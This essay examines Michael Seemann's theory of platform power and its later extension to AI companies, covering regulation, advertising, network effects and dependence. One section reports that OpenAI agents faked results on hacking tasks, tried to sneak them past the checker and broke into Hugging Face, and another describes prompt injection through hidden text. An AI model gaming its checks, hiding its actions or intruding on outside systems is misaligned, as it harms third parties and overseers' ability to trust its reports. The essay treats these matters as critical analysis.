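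Seemann predicted that companies would respond to regulation by rebuilding their infrastructure until it met the new requirements and ran smoothly again. Apple's response to the European Union's Digital Markets Act fits this prediction well. From March 2024 the law obliged Apple to allow rival app stores on the iPhone in the EU. Apple complied, but it still checked the apps and introduced a new fee. Developers there nevertheless gained a route to customers that Apple had refused them for sixteen years. Regulation therefore loosened Apple's control a little, a possibility Seemann hardly allowed for in his scepticism.

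#### Three bubbles

The forecast that has most clearly missed so far concerns advertising. Seemann follows Tim Hwang, a former Google employee who compared the automated sale of users' attention with the mortgage securities behind the crash of 2007. Buyers of either product could no longer tell what was in the bundle. Seemann cites Uber and eBay as evidence that online advertising barely works. Uber cut most of its online advertising budget without a measurable loss of business, and eBay found its search advertisements useless. However, Uber sued for fraud, so its experience may only show that nobody saw the advertisements.

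Google's advertising revenue rose from 147 billion dollars in 2020 to 265 billion in 2024, and Meta's from 84 billion to 161 billion. These figures don't prove that the advertising works, because a bubble can grow for years before it bursts. Meta provided better evidence when it estimated that Apple's limits on tracking would cost it about 10 billion dollars in 2022. Advertisers evidently thought targeting was worth paying for. Seemann had expected Google and Facebook to survive a crash even without targeting, because they would still control access to billions of people.

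Seemann's ninth forecast qualifies the whole book. A platform can sell information only to people who don't have it, so it grows by restricting access further, and Seemann believes that markets overestimate how well these restrictions hold. A new file-sharing service like Napster could break them, or voters could object to paying for artificial scarcity. He saw a first sign in BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that made up about a third of Europe's upload traffic in 2018. He also declines to offer a final political economy of the platform for this reason. He compares today's profit-seeking platforms to Carl Benz's first car, which looked like a carriage because nobody yet knew what a car should look like.

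The tenth forecast, which Seemann also describes as a bubble bursting, is the hardest to judge because he names no event that would show it had come true. He argues that mass media gave each nation a common stage and claimed to represent its social groups, whereas social media let groups form around a hashtag or a grievance. In his view, parties cannot represent such groups, so national democracy loses its basis. One part of the forecast can be checked. He expected the emergency rules that Facebook and Twitter adopted for the 2020 American election to become standard worldwide. Meta again blocked new political advertisements in the last week of the 2024 campaign, but X had gone back to selling them.

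The Bitcoin forecast still awaits its premise, a steep fall in demand for fossil fuels.

### What Seemann recommends

Seemann thinks most existing remedies for platform power address the wrong problem. A group of German public figures proposed a charter of digital rights in 2016, including a right to equal treatment by algorithms. He argues that rights work against a state because violating them damages its legitimacy, whereas a platform draws its power from people's decisions to join, and they sign away much of their protection when they click "accept". Antitrust law addresses market power, which he regards as a symptom. Decentralised services are harder to search and slow to update, and cooperatives tend not to seek dominance.

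He wants to attack exclusive control over connections instead. The easiest step would be to legalise substitution attacks. German copyright law forbids circumventing technical protections, which keeps many outsiders from making their products work with a platform against its owner's wishes.

Seemann also argues that the state should run platforms itself, and proposes a "public stack" of open-source software, built from the bottom up over at least ten years. He thinks that Gaia-X, a European cloud project, failed because it started at the top, without the skills or the users, and ended up relying on Google and Amazon. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has since begun roughly where he would, by moving about 30,000 government workplaces from Microsoft Office to the free LibreOffice.

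Seemann's most original idea is a trade union for logins. Many services let people sign in through Facebook, Google or Apple. If a users' organisation provided this login instead, it could bargain with platforms by threatening to withhold its members' connections. Such a union would be hard to start, because platforms have no reason to accept a small union's login, and few people would join a union whose login doesn't work anywhere. Seemann says that someone must force the platforms to accept it, which means relying on the regulation he distrusts.

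Seemann also returns to his 2016 suggestion that users should be able to choose who sorts their feed. He argues that competition would discipline the providers, as it already can in web search, where Google's rivals index the same public pages. Bluesky has offered feeds built by outsiders since 2023, so the idea is workable, at least where most posts are public. On Facebook, an outside provider would need to see what people share with friends, which would create a privacy risk. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an outside developer's app, in an affair that Seemann dismisses as a pseudo-scandal.

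The last proposal would use platform power to cut carbon emissions. Seemann takes it from Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, which borrows from a 2018 paper by Delton Chen. Central banks would issue a digital currency, the Carbon Coin, for every tonne of carbon dioxide that somebody stores or avoids emitting, and would guarantee its exchange rate. Each payment would carry a record of its carbon footprint. Platforms could then use these records to rank sellers, steer buyers towards cleaner goods and block the dirtiest transactions. States that refused to cooperate would risk being cut off, as Iran's banks were from SWIFT.

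Seemann admits that certifying the savings would be expensive and prone to error. For instance, the certifiers would have to decide whether a country that earns coins by leaving oil in the ground would otherwise have pumped it. The certifiers and a handful of central banks would also hold all six of his control regimes over the world's money, and he does not say who could overrule them.

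## From platforms to AI companies: Seemann's analysis from 2023 to 2026

None of the book's ten forecasts concerns artificial intelligence. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eighteen months after the book came out, and Seemann soon wrote a study of the new systems' effects on work. He has since discussed them mainly in his newsletter, most recently in *Krasse Links No 94* of late November 2026. Over these years he came to write less about platforms and more about dependence, a concept he had used in the book to explain single relationships such as the one between Google and the German publishers.

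### A study of work

Seemann's *Künstliche Intelligenz, Large Language Models, ChatGPT und die Arbeitswelt der Zukunft* (2023) reviews research for the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation close to the German trade unions. A large language model learns the patterns of language by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text. According to Böckler Impuls' *Ein Job für die KI* (2023), the foundation's summary of the review, Seemann found that this training enables a model to hold a conversation, follow instructions and solve puzzles. He suspected that the tendency to invent facts, and sometimes sources, was inherent in the method.

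He expected AI to threaten the jobs of call-centre staff, translators and editors of gossip magazines. Nurses, doctors, caretakers and building workers would treat it as one more piece of software. The largest group, which includes teachers, managers and most people in the media, would keep their jobs but do them very differently. By early November 2026, in *Krasse Links No 93*, he no longer counted translators among the threatened. He wrote that translators, like programmers and copywriters, still have their jobs but now mostly correct machine drafts.

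Two passages in the foundation's summary come close to the book's themes, though it doesn't mention network effects or control regimes. Seemann warned that employers could measure how carefully people word their emails and how intensively they keep up contacts inside the firm, which is much the same kind of search that he had called the graph regime. He also suggested that unions remind employers of their own weak position, since a firm that buys AI services becomes more dependent on the provider. He later wrote in No 93 that the study had already described language as a landscape of plausible paths that both people and models have learned to navigate.

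### Dependence takes over

By 2026 Seemann was calling his theory relational materialism. *Der relationale Materialismus* sets out one of its main claims, that expectations are material. Seemann offers the financial markets as proof, because people can borrow money against what they expect. This shows that expectations have consequences, but few people would call them material for that reason, and Seemann grants that he doesn't mean the word in its classical sense.

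Seemann treats anything people cannot easily replace as material, which is easier to see in his work on supply chains. Nike can replace the factories that make its shoes, but they can't replace Nike, because international treaties protect its brand. The brand consists of legal rights and customers' opinions of it, yet it restricts the factories more than their machines do.

Seemann connected the book with the AI industry in 2025. In a talk proposal for that year's congress of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, he listed the race towards artificial general intelligence and Nvidia's worldwide expansion of data centres among the phenomena that platform power explains, and he named his dissertation as the source of the concept. The organisers rejected the talk. In November 2025 he gave a talk in Leipzig about the path from platform power to an "AI coup", and a chapter in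 the 2026 collection *KI und Demokratie* ("AI and Democracy") develops his theory of dependence through supply chains, platforms and AI. The proposal only asserts the connection to AI companies. Four concepts from the book that he kept using show more clearly how far its concepts carried over.

#### Expectation

Under Seemann's 2021 definition, a preselection became a platform only once people relied on it. He now distinguishes three layers: what exists, what a person expects, and what that person expects others to expect. In *Krasse Links No 92*, from October 2026, he used them to explain why software companies are hard to dislodge. The programmer Brandon Thomas had used Anthropic's model Claude to rebuild Adobe's main programs, including Photoshop and Premiere, and released the results as free software. Seemann found the early versions impressive but doubted that they would bring Adobe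 down, because its customers are tied to file formats, practised hand movements and the programs their colleagues use, which AI cannot simply reprogram. He doesn't refer to his definition of a platform here, but it is fairly safe to infer that the three layers grew out of the word "expected" in it.

#### Language

Seemann himself makes part of the connection between platforms and language models. The book counts languages among the platforms, and the title of his 2023 essay on the graph capture of language applies the book's term "graph capture" to language models. The notes to the April 2026 podcast *Warum wir abhängiger sind als wir denken* ("Why We Are More Dependent Than We Think") list platform power, network effects and how language itself becomes an infrastructure as topics.

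No 93 gives the fuller argument, which treats every word as a bet that the listener knows it. Someone who asks for a *Krapfen* in Hamburg loses the bet because doughnuts have another name there. Each customer who uses the local word makes the alternative a little less useful. Language models could have a similar effect on a much larger scale. In *Krasse Links No 75* (December 2025), Seemann had already recommended an essay on this danger by the AI researcher Deepak Varuvel Dennison, who argues that much human knowledge belongs to particular places and that the models make it more uniform.

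#### The dividual

In *Die Macht der Plattformen*, Seemann used Deleuze's word "dividual" for a person whom services address through traits shared with others. By 2026 he was applying it to everyone in every situation. In late summer he wrote that people are dividuals because they watch one another watching the world. He criticised his own assumption, in his 2014 book, that people were self-determined individuals who needed only better filters.

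In No 94 he applied the idea to Nvidia, whose board had dismissed its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and reinstated him less than two weeks later. The company lost 1.1 trillion dollars in market value after the dismissal and regained a trillion after his return. The *Financial Times* thought it absurd that one man could be worth so much more than his replacement. Seemann answered that investors were valuing a founder's permission to take risks, such as financing his own customers, that they would never allow an appointed manager, however similar the two might be in character. His explanation is attractive, but he does not separate the value of this permission from the effects of the scandal and the uncertainty about who would run the firm. This use shares only the word "dividual" with the book, where the dividual was a target of control and not a theory of character.

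#### The cost of refusal

Seemann's later analysis most clearly continues the book in its use of Grewal's idea of pressure to join a standard. In No 93, he returns to Grewal's three stages and restates the middle one in his new terms, arguing that those who refuse an unavoidable standard lose out because bets on the alternatives often fail.

He measures that expense against a person's fallback option, which he calls BATNA after a term from negotiation theory, the "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". The gap between a path and its fallback has the symbol K_F_ab. To value a path he adapts a formula from AI research. In *Krasse Links No 83*, also from April 2026, it takes this form, where p is the probability of success and U the benefit or loss that follows:

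Q = p × U(success) + (1 − p) × U(failure)

Suppose that a chatbot handles nine out of ten customer enquiries correctly, that each success is worth 10 euros to the firm and that each failure costs it 20. An enquiry is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 euros. A rival that succeeds eight times out of ten is worth 4 euros, so the firm's dependence on the first provider is 3 euros per enquiry. If the rival catches up, the gap shrinks to the cost of switching. (The figures are invented. Seemann gives none.)

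He adds that people tend to round p up to 1. His example is Raffi Krikorian, a manager at Mozilla, whose Tesla had driven itself without trouble until it crashed. Chatbot users, too, stop checking after a few weeks of good answers. The mistakes they miss are less obvious than a car crash, and Seemann expects them to accumulate.

Seemann uses K_F_ab for risk, value, dependence, power and a company's protection from competitors. This makes the idea widely applicable, but it loses a distinction that the book took from Grewal. A provider can produce the same gap by offering a better model, which customers would hardly complain about, or by making it painful to leave, which regulators would have good reason to look at.

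The change also affects Seemann's concept of sovereignty. In the book, a platform was sovereign if it could change its rules at any time and disappoint its users. Seemann now defines sovereignty as not having to take a particular path, which can apply to customers and states as well as operators. A government that can switch its offices to another AI provider is sovereign in this sense even if it has no model of its own.

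### Selling protection

Seemann's most detailed account of an AI company's conduct is in *Krasse Links No 91* (September 2026). OpenAI had given two models nearly unsolvable hacking tasks. Agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks step by step, found a way to fake the results and then looked for a way to get them past the checker. In the process they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Commentators wrote of an emerging civilisation of agents. Seemann offered a simpler explanation based on a training method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers give a model tasks whose answers can be checked automatically and reinforce whatever leads to a correct answer. The method has taught models to program and hack very well, but it also rewards cheating that the check fails to catch.

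Seemann wants companies to be liable for what their agents do, and he wants a ban on this training unless a person inspects every solution before it goes into the training data. He admits that the second rule would slow the companies down considerably, since a model may produce millions of solutions. The rule might also achieve less than he hopes. He writes that models trained this way get better at hiding what they did, and a tired reviewer would be easier to fool.

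Liability seems the more practical demand. In the same issue, Seemann endorses the writer Ted Chiang's criticism of Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document of values meant to guide the model. Chiang objected that software cannot take responsibility and suggested that Anthropic accept product liability for Claude instead. Seemann expects the companies to refuse, because he thinks they talk about moral machines to avoid being held responsible.

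Two months later, in No 94, he compared OpenAI and Anthropic to mafia bosses who offer protection from a danger they created. He took the argument from an article by Zeb Larson in *Fast Company*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doubts that anyone can patch all the flaws AI will find, and Jason Clinton of Anthropic speaks of a "vulnerability tsunami". Meanwhile, OpenAI runs a programme called Patch the Planet that searches open-source software for flaws, and both companies are moving into the security business.

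The same issue quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, at length. "We were never secure", he says, and the vulnerabilities "have always existed". A few hundred people in the world used to be capable of the most difficult attacks, he says, and AI has now given beginners many of their skills. By his account, he can now take a Microsoft security update on his own Mac, work out which flaw it repairs and write a program that exploits it, although he still needs some expertise.

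Seemann observes that the flaws are old and that AI has made them much cheaper to exploit. Because the flaws are old, the companies can fairly present the search for them as a public service, and software firms were already paying hackers to break into their products twenty years ago. Because exploiting them is now so much cheaper, Seemann is also right that AI's makers helped to create the danger. He argues that an attack costs almost nothing to start, while the cost of maintaining every system soars. The comparison with the mafia also fails because a racketeer can call off the threat once he has his money. OpenAI and Anthropic can't, since anyone can download capable models from other developers and run them without permission. The Hugging Face case supports the charge better, because OpenAI's own agents did the damage there.

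In the same issue, Seemann argues that the weakness is more fundamental than faulty code. Security engineers have long tried to keep data separate from instructions, but a language model receives both in the same form, so a sentence hidden in a web page or an email can work as a command. If language has become infrastructure, as the podcast notes suggest, any text could now be used for an attack.

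The book's regulation paradox would fit here, though Seemann doesn't apply it. A state that relied on AI companies to repair its software would give them a public task and become more dependent on them.

### Doubts about what AI can do

No 94 also deals with the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it with Claude in November 2026, and two independently developed proof checkers accepted the formal version. When Seemann wrote, mathematicians were still examining whether the formal statement expresses the hypothesis. He called the problem probably solved and pointed out that the proof checker Lean confirms only the logical steps, so a person has to judge the statement. He is right, but checking a statement takes far less work than finding or checking the proof.

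He also argued that AI systems can find a proof but cannot give up when there is none, and he compared this with Alan Turing's 1936 result that no procedure can decide for every mathematical statement whether it is provable. As evidence, he cited an experiment in which agents working on the research questions of unpublished papers persisted with approaches that had obviously failed. Turing's result doesn't explain their persistence, because it applies to every fixed method, whoever carries it out, and human mathematicians cannot always tell whether a proof exists either. Despite this limit, AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research, though it remains weaker at choosing questions and judging results.

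Seemann's economic point in No 93 is better. He argues that as machines produce more results, people who can check them become more valuable, because nothing can replace their judgement. He cites an experiment with readers of the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Those who had to tell real photographs from AI images then trusted all news less, including the paper's own, but visited its site more often and were more likely to keep their subscriptions.

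### ChatGPT and the six control regimes

The following table applies Seemann's six regimes to ChatGPT. The analysis is not his own, as he does not go through the regimes for an AI service in his newsletters of autumn 2026.

| Regime | What OpenAI can do in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Set the technical form in which outside apps describe their functions |
| Access | Review apps, close accounts and exclude whole countries |
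| Query | Train the model to prefer certain websites or apps when it looks something up |
| Interface | Choose how much of the model's reasoning users see, and where sources and advertisements appear |
| Connection | Refuse a request or stop a conversation at a usage limit |
| Graph | Search a user's earlier conversations for details to use in a new one |

All six regimes apply to OpenAI, whereas only some apply to an interface platform like the IBM PC. The graph regime fits least well, because the stored conversations link a person to topics and seldom to other people. The table also leaves out OpenAI's most obvious power, which is to shape the content of ChatGPT's answers. Facebook connects people who already have something to say to each other, whereas ChatGPT mostly writes the reply itself. A company with this power hardly needs to hide or block anything, and the book has no separate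 regime for it.

### How much network power an AI company has

In Seemann's theory, control matters little unless users lose something by leaving. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but a large audience is not in itself a network effect. WhatsApp becomes less useful to people when a friend they write to there stops using it, whereas other ChatGPT users hardly notice when someone leaves. Another Podcast's *The end of the network effect* also concludes that OpenAI has many users but little to hold them, no technology that others lack, and established competitors with better distribution. One of those competitors, Google, reported more than a billion monthly users for its Gemini app in October 2026.

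OpenAI has tried to create the missing effect. In October 2025, after its plug-ins had failed, it opened ChatGPT to outside apps, including Spotify. This could start the same loop between users and apps as on the iPhone. But the apps use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024, so developers can offer much the same service through Claude. In the book's terms, OpenAI is building a service platform on top of a protocol platform that a competitor started.

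Something similar has happened with OpenAI's interface for programmers. Many other providers accept requests in the same format, and so do programs for running open-weight models, which anyone can download. A customer can often switch by changing an address, a password and the name of the model. IBM lost control of the PC in much the same way once Compaq's machines accepted the same commands. The best open-weight models limit what OpenAI and its closest competitors can charge, but they are some months behind the leading models and so don't replace them for the hardest tasks.

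Users do have some reasons to stay. ChatGPT remembers their earlier conversations, and a company may have built its procedures around one model. These switching costs rise with a customer's own use, not with the number of other customers. User feedback that improves the model for everybody would count as a network effect under Seemann's definition, but it has not stopped competitors from catching up.

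In No 92 Seemann explains why people who dislike Elon Musk still post on X. Users can't take their followers to another service, and those who left scattered over Mastodon, Bluesky, Threads and LinkedIn. X therefore only needs to be better than the fallback in each circle of users. He mentions that the journalist Casey Newton went back because AI developers hold their discussions there, a textbook network effect that benefits X but not the models those developers build.

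The gap to the fallback option describes AI companies better than network power does, because it doesn't require users to depend on one another. It also shows how much the companies themselves depend on others. The book treated a platform's money mainly as a result of its power, but AI companies need enormous sums before they have such power. In No 92 Seemann cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that the largest cloud companies will issue a record 420 billion dollars of debt in 2027, 60 per cent more than in 2026, and he argues that the industry now borrows almost regardless of the interest rate. Nick Srnicek, whose definition of a platform was once Seemann's starting point, emphasises this dependence more in *Silicon Empires*, which examines the companies' competing strategies and their ties to rival states.
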